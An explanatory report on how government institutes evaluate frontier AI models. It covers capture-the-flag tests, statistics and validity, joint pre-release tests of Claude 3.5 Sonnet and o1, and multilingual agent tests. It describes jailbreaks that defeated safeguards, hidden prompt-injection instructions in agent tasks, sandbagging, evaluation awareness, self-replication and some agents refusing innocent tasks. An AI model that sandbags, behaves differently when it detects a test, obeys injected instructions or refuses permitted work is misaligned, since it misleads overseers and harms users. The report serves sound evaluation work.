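# Coverage and Validity of Government Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

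## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what makes a test valid

Government evaluations of frontier AI models are tests that public bodies run on the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The testers look mainly for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a chemical weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse (refusal training, filters and account controls). Much of the testing happens before a model's public release. The best-known testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and an American centre usually called CAISI, whose official name has changed twice.

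The usefulness of a test result depends on whether the test measures what its makers intend, whether a finding about a trained model also holds for the product people use, and whether testers can keep up with new releases.

### The institutes

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that only a few private organisations were then evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the companies that built them, and that no outsider could verify the results. It added that some tests bear on national security and need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The government also said the institute would not be a regulator, take responsibility for release decisions, or aim to designate any system "safe". The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to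 Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, and now sits in the Cabinet Office (UK AISI, *AI Security Institute*, government website).

The American tester began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay within the agency. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a new name for the same core mission. The tone was different, though. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying of AI in May, "We're not going to regulate it."

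The centre was renamed a second time in 2026. An executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, and the centre is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published work carries the older name, CAISI.

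The two institutes' mandates differ, which affects what they test. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page commits the centre to work on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to assess American adversaries' systems. AISI started with a wider list that included persuasion, bias, effects on democracy and the possible loss of human control over AI. It still studies how AI might influence people's views and whether models could copy themselves or evade oversight.

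Neither AISI nor CAISI licenses models, and both need a developer's consent to examine a closed model before release. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary collaboration, and CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Once an open-weight model is released, the institutes can test it without consent because anyone can download and run its parameters. Unlike the two institutes, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers over developers under EU law.

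Several other countries, including Singapore, Canada, France and Japan, have their own institutes. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

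### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model would help criminals break into company networks, so it tests the model on hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. Each puzzle hides a secret string of characters, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or website, and the solver has to exploit the weakness to read the flag.

Evaluators start with the risk and then choose the test tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to write down in advance why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure, called the measurement construct. For a hacking test, the construct might be "the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in unfamiliar software without human help", which is already much narrower than "the risk of real attacks".

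Turning a construct into tasks takes expert labour. The data company Scale AI built DualChem, a chemistry test, in partnership with CAISI. Experts selected its 600 questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale did not publish the questions, so that no model could have learned them in training. It tested roughly 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best scored about 67%. These scores leave room for a stronger model to do better. A test is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them.

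To test an unreleased model, the institute needs the developer to supply a checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training, which may differ from the version the public later gets. In November 2025, for example, AISI published results for a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The developer may also provide a version with some safeguards removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

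A language model only produces text. To attempt a hacking puzzle, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output so that it can work in steps. Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write (a token is a word or part of one). Both the scaffold and the budget affect the score. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computation changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. Its work with the security company Irregular on hacking tasks also indicated that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

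Elicitation means adjusting prompts, scaffold and settings to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators can tune their set-up too closely to the tasks in the test and get an inflated score. NAAIMES therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, using two to five tasks for a first look, 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported result. Nobody examines this last group until the tuning is over. A small test then has few tasks left for the final score, perhaps a dozen out of 50.

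Models give varying answers on repeated tries, even with the randomness setting at zero, so the evaluators run each puzzle several times. How they combine the attempts changes what the score means. If a model solves a puzzle with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

If a model succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$ on each independent try, its average success rate is 10%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 65%. The average better measures how dependable the model's help would be, but the 65% is more relevant for an attacker who loses nothing by failing.

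Scoring the puzzles is easy, because a program can check whether the model produced the right string. A long answer about laboratory procedure needs a judge, often another language model, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare such a judge with human graders on a representative sample. They should also read transcripts, since refusals, software bugs and shortcuts may not show up in a total score.

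Governments have so far written more guidance on how to produce a score than on how to interpret and use it. The NAAIMES members left the interpretation of results out of their document's scope, along with safeguard tests and the specific problems of AI agents, although they think many of their practices apply to agents too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that CAISI put out for comment in January 2026, covers analysis and reporting, but only for automated benchmarks.

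### Ability, safeguards and unprompted behaviour

The hacking puzzles test capability, meaning what a model can do when skilled people try to get the most out of it. In a safeguard test, evaluators act as misusers and try to extract help that the model or its filters should withhold. In February 2026, AISI published one such attack, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a system's protections across many different requests. The strength of a model's safeguards can vary independently of its capability, so evaluators can't infer from a capability score how hard the safeguards are to break.

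Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave. Evaluators set up an ordinary-looking task that contains an opportunity to do something wrong, and count how often the model takes it. AISI has used this method to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Elicitation has to work differently here, because pushing a model towards a behaviour does not show whether the behaviour arises by itself. Realism matters more than effort. NAAIMES warns that a model may act differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators call this recognition evaluation awareness.

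One exercise can mix these kinds of evidence. DualChem's accuracy score measures ability, but Scale also found that, in most cases, models answered questions they had themselves identified as open to misuse.

Measuring how much a model helps people calls for an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who do not. A model's puzzle score exaggerates its value to experienced hackers if they finish no faster with it than with a search engine, but the score may understate the danger if beginners start to succeed with the model's help. Official guidance on such studies is still provisional. CAISI announced a draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and the public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

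### From base model to product

Reports of a test often refer simply to "the model", which can mean several different things. Developers first train a network on an enormous collection of text to predict text. The result is a base model in the strict sense, which has absorbed knowledge and skill but continues documents and does not reliably follow instructions. Further training turns it into a model that converses, uses tools and refuses certain requests. This trained model on its own is the underlying model. The developer or a customer then adds written instructions, tools, filters, account controls and an interface to make the deployed product that people use, and keeps changing these additions after launch.

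| Layer | What it contains | Tests that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Knowledge and skills from pretraining | Studies of what filtering the training data removes |
| Underlying model, reduced-safeguard version | Instruction-following and tool use, with fewer refusals | Capability tests |
| Underlying model, as trained for release | The same abilities, plus refusal training and trained-in tendencies | Propensity tests; safeguard tests of refusals |
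| Deployed product | Instructions, tools, filters, account controls, interface, later updates | Safeguard tests of the whole system; monitoring after release |

The institute ran the hacking puzzles on a version with reduced safeguards, using its own scaffold, so the results suggest what someone who had got past the safeguards could do but don't show what an ordinary subscriber would get. The product may do less than the bare model because a filter blocks requests the model would have answered, or more because it has a search tool or a memory of past sessions.

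New kinds of failure can also appear when a model is built into a product. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) contrasts a general-purpose model that makes up a historical fact with a customer-service chatbot that makes up a refund policy and an autonomous agent that then pays the wrong refund. The Singapore institute recommends testing through the same access that users have, with the real tools, filters and memory in place. AISI wrote in February 2026 that the network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems, but that the science of how to do so is not yet settled.

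### Coverage, validity and reliability

If a model solves 80% of the hacking puzzles, whether that is a sign of danger depends first on coverage, the share of the relevant tasks and settings that the puzzles sample. A typical set might include flawed websites, weak encryption and programs with memory errors. Real intruders also choose their victims, trick employees into giving up passwords, move from one machine to the next and try to stay unnoticed for weeks. A set that includes none of these tasks has poor coverage, however many puzzles it contains.

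Public benchmarks can leave large gaps in coverage. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks, sorted by the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. None of the questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The finding applies to public benchmarks of that kind, not to all government testing. AISI, for example, released a set of self-replication tests called RepliBench in 2025. But the finding suggests that an evaluator who relies on ready-made tests will miss whatever those tests leave out.

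Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability or risk that evaluators intend to measure. A model might pass a hacking puzzle because it can hack, because its training data included a published solution, or because the scoring program is faulty. Caban describes a review of ten popular agent benchmarks in which seven had flawed tasks, and agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. The 80% score would also lack construct validity as a measure of "the risk of attacks" if it reflected only skill at puzzles, since risk depends on who has access to the model and what they want, as well as on what it can do.

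A test has external validity if its result holds outside the test. Every capture-the-flag puzzle is known in advance to have a solution, nobody monitors the network, and a clumsy attempt has no consequences. A cyber range, a simulated network on which the model must carry out a multi-step attack, is more realistic, but without active defenders it still omits much of what makes intrusion hard.

Reliability means that a repeat of the test, or another team's run of it, gives the same result. This is partly a statistical problem. Suppose a model solves 20 of 40 puzzles. If the evaluators care only about those 40, repeated runs will estimate the score precisely. If they want to generalise to similar puzzles, and treat the 40 as a random sample, the usual 95% interval runs from about 35% to 65%. AI 800-3, a NIST publication on benchmark statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set from what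 NIST calls generalized accuracy. NIST statisticians tested a method for estimating generalized accuracy on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Intervals of this kind don't correct for poor coverage, so a test made up of a thousand website puzzles would give a precise estimate of performance on website puzzles only.

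High reliability can even be misleading, because two teams may get identical scores from the same faulty puzzles. Caban points out that judges who agree about a distorted input have only agreed on the distortion. He also proposes that losses of validity multiply from stage to stage. If a test keeps 70% of its validity when the tasks are written, 80% in the simulation and 75% in the judging, it retains 42% overall ($0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.75$). Caban presents this as a heuristic, and could not put a number on the judging stage for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined.

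### Why failure proves little

If a model breaks into a test machine and the transcript shows that it did not cheat, the model can do that task. If it fails, lack of ability is only one of many possible reasons. The model may have refused. The prompt may have been unclear, the scaffold poorly designed or the token budget too small. The provider may have served a degraded copy of the model. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting it.

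For this reason evaluators treat capability scores as lower bounds. Write $s(e)$ for the model's true success rate under a given elicitation set-up $e$, meaning a particular choice of prompt, scaffold, budget and so on. What the model is capable of is the best rate that any set-up would produce, and the testers have tried only some of them:

$$\text{capability} = \max_{e}\, s(e) \;\geq\; s(e_{\text{test}}).$$

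Evaluators can also miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds at a task on 5% of tries has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, and the evaluators may then record that it cannot do the task. An attacker who makes a hundred independent tries with the same model has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The inequality holds for the true success rate, but a score from a dozen puzzles can exceed that rate by luck. It also assumes that the model didn't cheat. If the model found the answer online or in a solution file left in the test environment (NAAIMES lists both among known forms of cheating), the score isn't a valid lower bound on its ability. And the bound applies only to ability at the tested tasks. The puzzles leave out defenders and consequences, so a model can do well on them and still be bad at breaking into real networks. The same score may therefore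 understate what the model can do with puzzles and overstate the threat it poses.

A model's failure on a test can still be useful evidence. If evaluators use tasks that are clearly easier than a real attack, put substantial resources into elicitation, and see the model fail hundreds of times, it is reasonable to think that the model can't carry out the real attack. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing in this way that a system lacks offensive cyber abilities. Evaluators must still judge, without relying on the score, whether the test tasks really are easier and whether outsiders could elicit much more from the model than the testers did. The British government acknowledged at the outset that its evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities, and it listed the problem of evaluators underestimating those abilities as a possible research subject for the new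 institute.

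## Tests run jointly by several institutes since 2024

In late 2024, AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, jointly tested two models before their release. Anthropic released the first, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October, and OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December. The institutes shared their initial findings with each developer before release and published a long technical report on each model soon afterwards.

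Although these tests are called joint, each institute ran its own, as US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained in the November report. The institutes worked together on methods and interpretation, but rarely repeated each other's measurements.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

The first exercise covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison, the institutes also tested the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not on every task.

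CAISI's biology test used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on practical laboratory research. The five sets contain 1,166 questions, which biologists with doctoral-level training had already answered to provide a human baseline. (AISI did not publish its own biology findings.) Elicitation made a large difference on the 600 questions about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Because the human experts had been allowed to use software, CAISI gave the upgraded Sonnet a Python interpreter loaded with biology packages. It also read the logs of trial runs and fixed recurring errors. The model scored slightly above the experts with these tools and well below them without. The same tools made no clear difference on a set of 33 questions about cloning DNA.

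For hacking, AISI used 47 capture-the-flag challenges, 32 of them private and 15 from a public competition. Experts rated each one on a scale from "technical non-expert" to "well-resourced nation state". Most tasks were rated at the two lowest levels, a few required an experienced professional, and none reached the nation-state levels. AISI left out social engineering, malicious code and knowledge of critical infrastructure. CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, and allowed ten attempts at each, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

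AISI staff also investigated some of the failures by hand, giving the model hints or correcting its course partway through to find out how much help it needed. In one apprentice-level task, which involved tampering with a website's cookies, the model couldn't write a working exploit even when staff supplied the right strategy and skeleton code. This is better evidence that the model lacked the ability than an unaided failure would be, because it rules out that the model merely overlooked the right approach.

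In the safeguard tests, both institutes got past the model's safeguards easily. They shared one attack, a prompt that AISI had developed against the June Sonnet, and both used harmful requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public collection. AISI had a language model mark each answer as compliant or not. The upgraded Sonnet complied with 77.8% of the requests on a single try and with 97.8% at least once in five tries. CAISI used an automated judge to grade helpfulness from 1 to 5, and for each of the four attacks CAISI tried, at least half the answers scored 4 or 5. Both sets of results suggest weak safeguards, but one institute's figure cannot be converted into the other's.

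CAISI checked its judge against 50 answers that its staff had graded themselves. The judge and the staff gave the same grade on 32 answers and were within one point of each other on 47. These figures probably overstate how well the judge agrees with staff, because the staff had tuned it on the same 50 answers. The judge was also a version of the tested model, modified so that it would not refuse to grade harmful text.

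### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

The second exercise dropped the safeguard tests and kept the other three areas. OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for release and often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. According to the December report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff ran the full set of tests, found that problems remained, adjusted the scaffold so that the model could recover from simple errors, and reran them all.

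The main hacking and software scores from the two exercises appear below. "Solved in ten" is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet (November) | Best comparison model | o1 (December) | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI hacking tasks, non-expert level, solved in ten | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| AISI hacking tasks, apprentice level, solved in ten | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
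| CAISI, Cybench, solved in ten | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| CAISI, machine-learning tasks, average score | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| AISI software engineering, average success | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| AISI general reasoning, average success | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The summary of the December report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, but the results chapter gives it as 36%. That level has only 13 or 14 tasks, so one extra success raises the score by about seven points.

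On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It did worse than Sonnet on AISI's software tasks, perhaps partly because it had trouble using tools. On one group of tasks that involved working with potentially faulty tools, o1 succeeded on 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The institutes warned that a version better adapted to tool use might score higher on many of the tests.

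CAISI also varied how it asked and scored the biology questions. On the cloning questions, o1 scored below the human experts when it answered once, but matched them when CAISI took its most frequent answer from 20 tries. CAISI then rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one, and scores generally fell. Multiple choice had probably helped the models eliminate wrong answers, but strict marking also lowered the scores, since many of o1's errors were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379.

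### Time, access and stated limits

The institutes described the time they had for each model only as "a limited period of access". In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, UK AISI had estimated that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with more manual elicitation, new attacks and some work by outside experts take another one to two weeks, and the most thorough assessments, which can include uplift studies, take several weeks. Most of the published work on Sonnet and o1 falls into the quickest of these categories. AISI cautioned in the same account against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

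AISI also said it needed a version of the model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, permission to train the model further, and regular discussions with the developer's own evaluators. To save time, it planned its experiments, scoring and draft reports before it received a model. It was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" version, but it did not know how similar the proxy had to be for the results to apply to the released model.

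Both reports open with a warning that the results don't indicate whether a model is safe or suitable for release. The institutes spent far less on each attempt than a human expert would have cost, so they thought the scores might understate what a determined user could achieve. They also advised against using the comparisons to rank models. In November, for instance, they had tuned their scaffolds mainly for the two Sonnet versions.

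### The same models a few weeks later

The two reports provide an unplanned check on reliability because, in December, CAISI retested the November models for comparison on the same two public benchmarks. The figures below are average scores over all attempts.

| Model | Cybench, November | Cybench, December | Machine-learning tasks, November | Machine-learning tasks, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
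| Upgraded Sonnet | 26.5% | 29.8% | 57.3% | 48.6% |
| June Sonnet | 25.3% | 26.2% | 46.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% | 23.6% |

The Cybench scores moved by about three points at most. The June Sonnet lost a third of its score on the machine-learning tasks, which come from a benchmark called MLAgentBench and require a model to improve another model's accuracy or speed. The December average covers eight tasks and the November average nine, but this doesn't explain the drop, because the June Sonnet also fell from 44% to 30% on the eight tasks common to both. Its score rose from 12% to 48% on one text-analysis task and fell from 47% to 3% on a task about making a language model run faster.

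CAISI got quite different scores from the same model on the same benchmark within weeks, after changing the test limits. In November it allowed five attempts of up to 60 messages each. In December it allowed ten attempts of up to 100 messages each, but capped the time a model's commands could run at 120 minutes. The new cap may have mattered more than the extra messages. In November the June Sonnet had used 89 minutes of running time on average, the upgraded Sonnet 73 and GPT-4o 59, and in December scores fell most for the models that had used the most time. This explanation is an inference from published averages, and the rules for submitting an answer had also changed.

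### The international network's exercises

The international network of institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024 in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks, one of which covered fourteen languages. NIST acknowledged that some of the benchmarks were probably saturated. The members accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together rather than produce new findings about Llama.

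The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The network published the results on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The same nine members took part, without the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

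*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. To test for leaks and fraud, the institutes gave two unnamed models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B), 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked for something criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. In a third group, an ordinary request contained a trap, such as a password in one of the posts the agent was asked to publish. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real harm.

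Model A passed an average of 46% of the tasks across languages (range 33% to 57%), and Model B passed 23% (range 14% to 35%). The best scores in the network's earlier exercise on conversation were about 99%. An agent could fail without behaving dangerously, either by refusing an innocent request or by being unable to operate the tools on a request with a trap. Such breakdowns occurred in about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, which weakens its construct validity as a measure of safety.

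The comparison between languages is also weak. English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, at about 40%, but only because of Model A. The institutes ran each task once per model and language. If the 156 tasks are treated as a random sample, a 40% pass rate has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Translation added more noise. A translator might change a name in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use, and the tool would then fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

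### Human and automated judges

People who knew each language well read the full record of every run, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and marked it as a pass or a fail. Two language models did the same. The institutes kept the automated verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not sway the human annotators, a lesson from the previous exercise. They then counted how often each automated judge disagreed with the humans:

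$$\text{discrepancy rate} = \frac{\text{runs on which human and judge disagree}}{\text{runs that the human could mark as pass or fail}}$$

In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the better judge disagreed with the humans on about 23% of runs on average and the other on about 28%. In individual languages, the rate ranged from 15% to 41% and tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These rates are worse than they look because humans passed only about 35% of all runs, so a judge that marked every run as a fail would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time or slightly more.

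The judges usually erred towards leniency, except in Mandarin. In one task, the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as innocent. In other tasks, the agent began doing something harmful and then stopped to ask a question. Humans failed the agent because it had started, but some judges passed it because it had not finished.

The human annotators also disagreed with one another about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and some were quicker than others to mark a run as impossible to judge. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test begins. The French institute improved the automated judging with a simpler change. It wrote a version of the judge's prompt without the instruction to identify the type of task, which the evaluators already knew.

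### How far the settings moved the results

The Korean institute varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each step. Model A's pass rates on the leak and fraud tests did not change significantly.

Britain, Australia and the European AI Office ran two open-weight models on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each changed different settings. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Removing a single tool or changing a single prompt made no significant difference.

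Doubling the token budget to five million produced almost no extra successes. CAISI found something similar in 2024, when halving the upgraded Sonnet's limit on Cybench from 100 messages to 50 lowered its score by less than one point. But o1 kept solving more tasks at message counts where the other models had levelled off, and by 2026 UK AISI found that large budgets mattered a great deal. The point at which extra budget stops helping seems to depend on the model, so a limit that was high enough for one generation may be too low for the next. UK AISI therefore suggests checking success rates at several budgets on a comparable model before the full test.

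Bugs in the test environment's simulated machines were a larger concern. The two models ran into them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the scores may have understated what the models could do.

### The network since 2025

The network took its present name, NAAIMES, at a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. It has since moved towards shared guidance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of each member's role in the three exercises, found no later exercise published by the network. Smaller groups have continued to run joint tests. The Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up the third exercise by testing whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee (*An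 Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). There has also been a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

The members met again in Seoul in 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance document. UK AISI reported that the members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

### What institutes must fix in advance

To get the same score from the same test, two institutes have to use the same version of the model from the same provider, the same tasks with the same bugs corrected, and the same scaffold and temperature. They also have to set the same limits on attempts, tokens and running time, and agree on how to combine attempts, what counts as a pass and how to treat technical failures. The name of a benchmark specifies few of these choices. CAISI's 2024 Cybench tests used 100 messages per attempt at a temperature of 1,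 while the network's baseline used 2.5 million tokens at 0.7, so a difference between their scores could come from the settings as easily as from the models.

Identical settings aren't always desirable, however, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to keep the scoring fixed, including the criteria and the graders, but to let prompts and settings vary when they want to know the most a model can do. Two institutes may then properly report different scores, and the higher one is usually the better estimate of the model's ability. The institutes should still expect to agree on the conclusion, as they did about Sonnet's safeguards.

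Evaluators need records to trace a disagreement afterwards. NAAIMES recommends keeping complete logs of the tested model and any automated judge, and recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting. It is less clear how much of this evaluators should publish. UK AISI reports that members meeting in San Diego could not agree on how flexible a common report template should be. The Canadian institute has since argued for being open about aims and methods while withholding sensitive test material. Withholding material prevents outsiders from repeating a test like AISI's, in which 32 of the 47 hacking tasks were private.

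## What the British institute measures, and how well its biology and chemistry tests stand for real risk

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) withholds much of its test material, and for two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises its work on more than 30 models and is the best public guide to what it tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the findings as a basis for policy and a help to companies deciding how to deploy their models, so policymakers and companies can overlook risks that the tests miss.

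### An inventory of the tests

| Domain | What AISI measures | Kind of task | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, developing malware | Hacking puzzles at four levels of difficulty; a cyber range | Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025 |
| Chemistry and biology | Knowledge, laboratory instructions, troubleshooting, DNA design | Open-ended questions, long written tasks, agent tasks, studies with volunteers | Models beat doctoral-level experts, by up to 60% on biology questions |
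| Autonomy | Long software tasks, simplified AI research | Agent tasks | Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Loss of control | Skills needed for self-replication; sandbagging | Simplified replication tasks; searches of test transcripts | The best replication score rose from under 5% to over 60%; no sign of unprompted sandbagging in over 2,700 transcripts |
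| Safeguards | Effort needed to defeat them | Attacks by experts | AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested |
| People and society | Persuasion, political information, emotional reliance, use of agents in finance | Randomised trials, surveys, analysis of online data | Larger models are more persuasive; a third of people surveyed had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year |

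AISI pooled its results and did not name the models, so readers can't compare individual models. Its charts show the best score achieved so far, which can never fall. AISI also warned that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't train them further and doesn't always build a special scaffold. In one check, two weeks of work on a hacking scaffold raised a leading model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also matched a basic one's performance with about 13% of the tokens.

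Unlike the rest of AISI's work, much of its research on people and society measures human behaviour. In experiments on political persuasion, AISI recorded participants' views before and after they talked with a model. Larger models shifted opinions more, and training aimed at persuasion had a greater effect than size. The same changes tended to make the models' claims less accurate. But in another AISI study, people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who used ordinary search improved their knowledge by almost the same amount.

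AISI also surveyed 2,028 people in Britain about emotional uses of AI, and 8% reported weekly use and 4% daily use. In separate work, it sorted more than 1,000 finance tools for AI agents by how much autonomy they allow. Studies like these can reveal a growing problem, but they can't show whether a new model is worse than the last one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to publish regular editions of the report, but as of late November 2026 it listed no second one on its blog. The cyber figures are the most out of date, since by spring 2026 two models had completed a whole simulated attack. AISI continued its work on human influence in separate studies. In April 2026, it reported that the way users phrase their input affects how much a model flatters or agrees with them. In June it released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, in five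 languages and in both text and speech. It also built a method for measuring how far text models can help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

### What the list leaves out

The Trends Report has no results on discrimination, although bias was among the institute's original subjects. It has none on privacy either, and AISI's main published work on that subject is the international network's exercise on agents that leak data. AISI also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit, published in February 2026, on how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks, but productivity results do not show who loses a job or earns less. In December 2025, AISI explained how it works with partners to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but the Trends Report has no test of how chatbots behave with young users.

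Some of these omissions are deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it studies social effects that follow closely from gains in capability, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". Its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's mission had "sharpened" in the year it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

Critics of that change object that it took matters of public concern out of the institute's scope. They argue that more people will encounter a biased model when applying for a job than will ever face an AI-assisted weapon. Defenders answer that a small body should concentrate on tests only a government can run. Universities and charities can study bias with public access to a model, but they can't consult classified knowledge about weapons. The government also expects regulators to deal with AI in the settings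 where people use it, so the bodies that already oversee employment would handle a biased hiring tool.

This division of labour works best for faults in a single product. It works less well when an underlying model passes a bias into hundreds of products, because each regulator sees only its own field and none may have examined the model before release. AISI often has access before release and could run a modest set of bias tests then, although this would take staff time from other work. The institute has studied persuasion and emotional reliance under its new name, so the word "security" has not confined it to weapons and hacking, and its omission of discrimination is a choice about priorities.

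### Exam questions for biologists and chemists

Even in the areas AISI covers, a score may be a poor measure of the risk. In biology, governments want to know whether a model would help someone make a weapon they could not have made otherwise. Nobody can test this directly. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that safe tests cannot reproduce advanced laboratories perfectly, and should not try to. Evaluators therefore use exam questions, written laboratory instructions and experiments with volunteers. Each method is closer to the real activity than the one before, and costs more.

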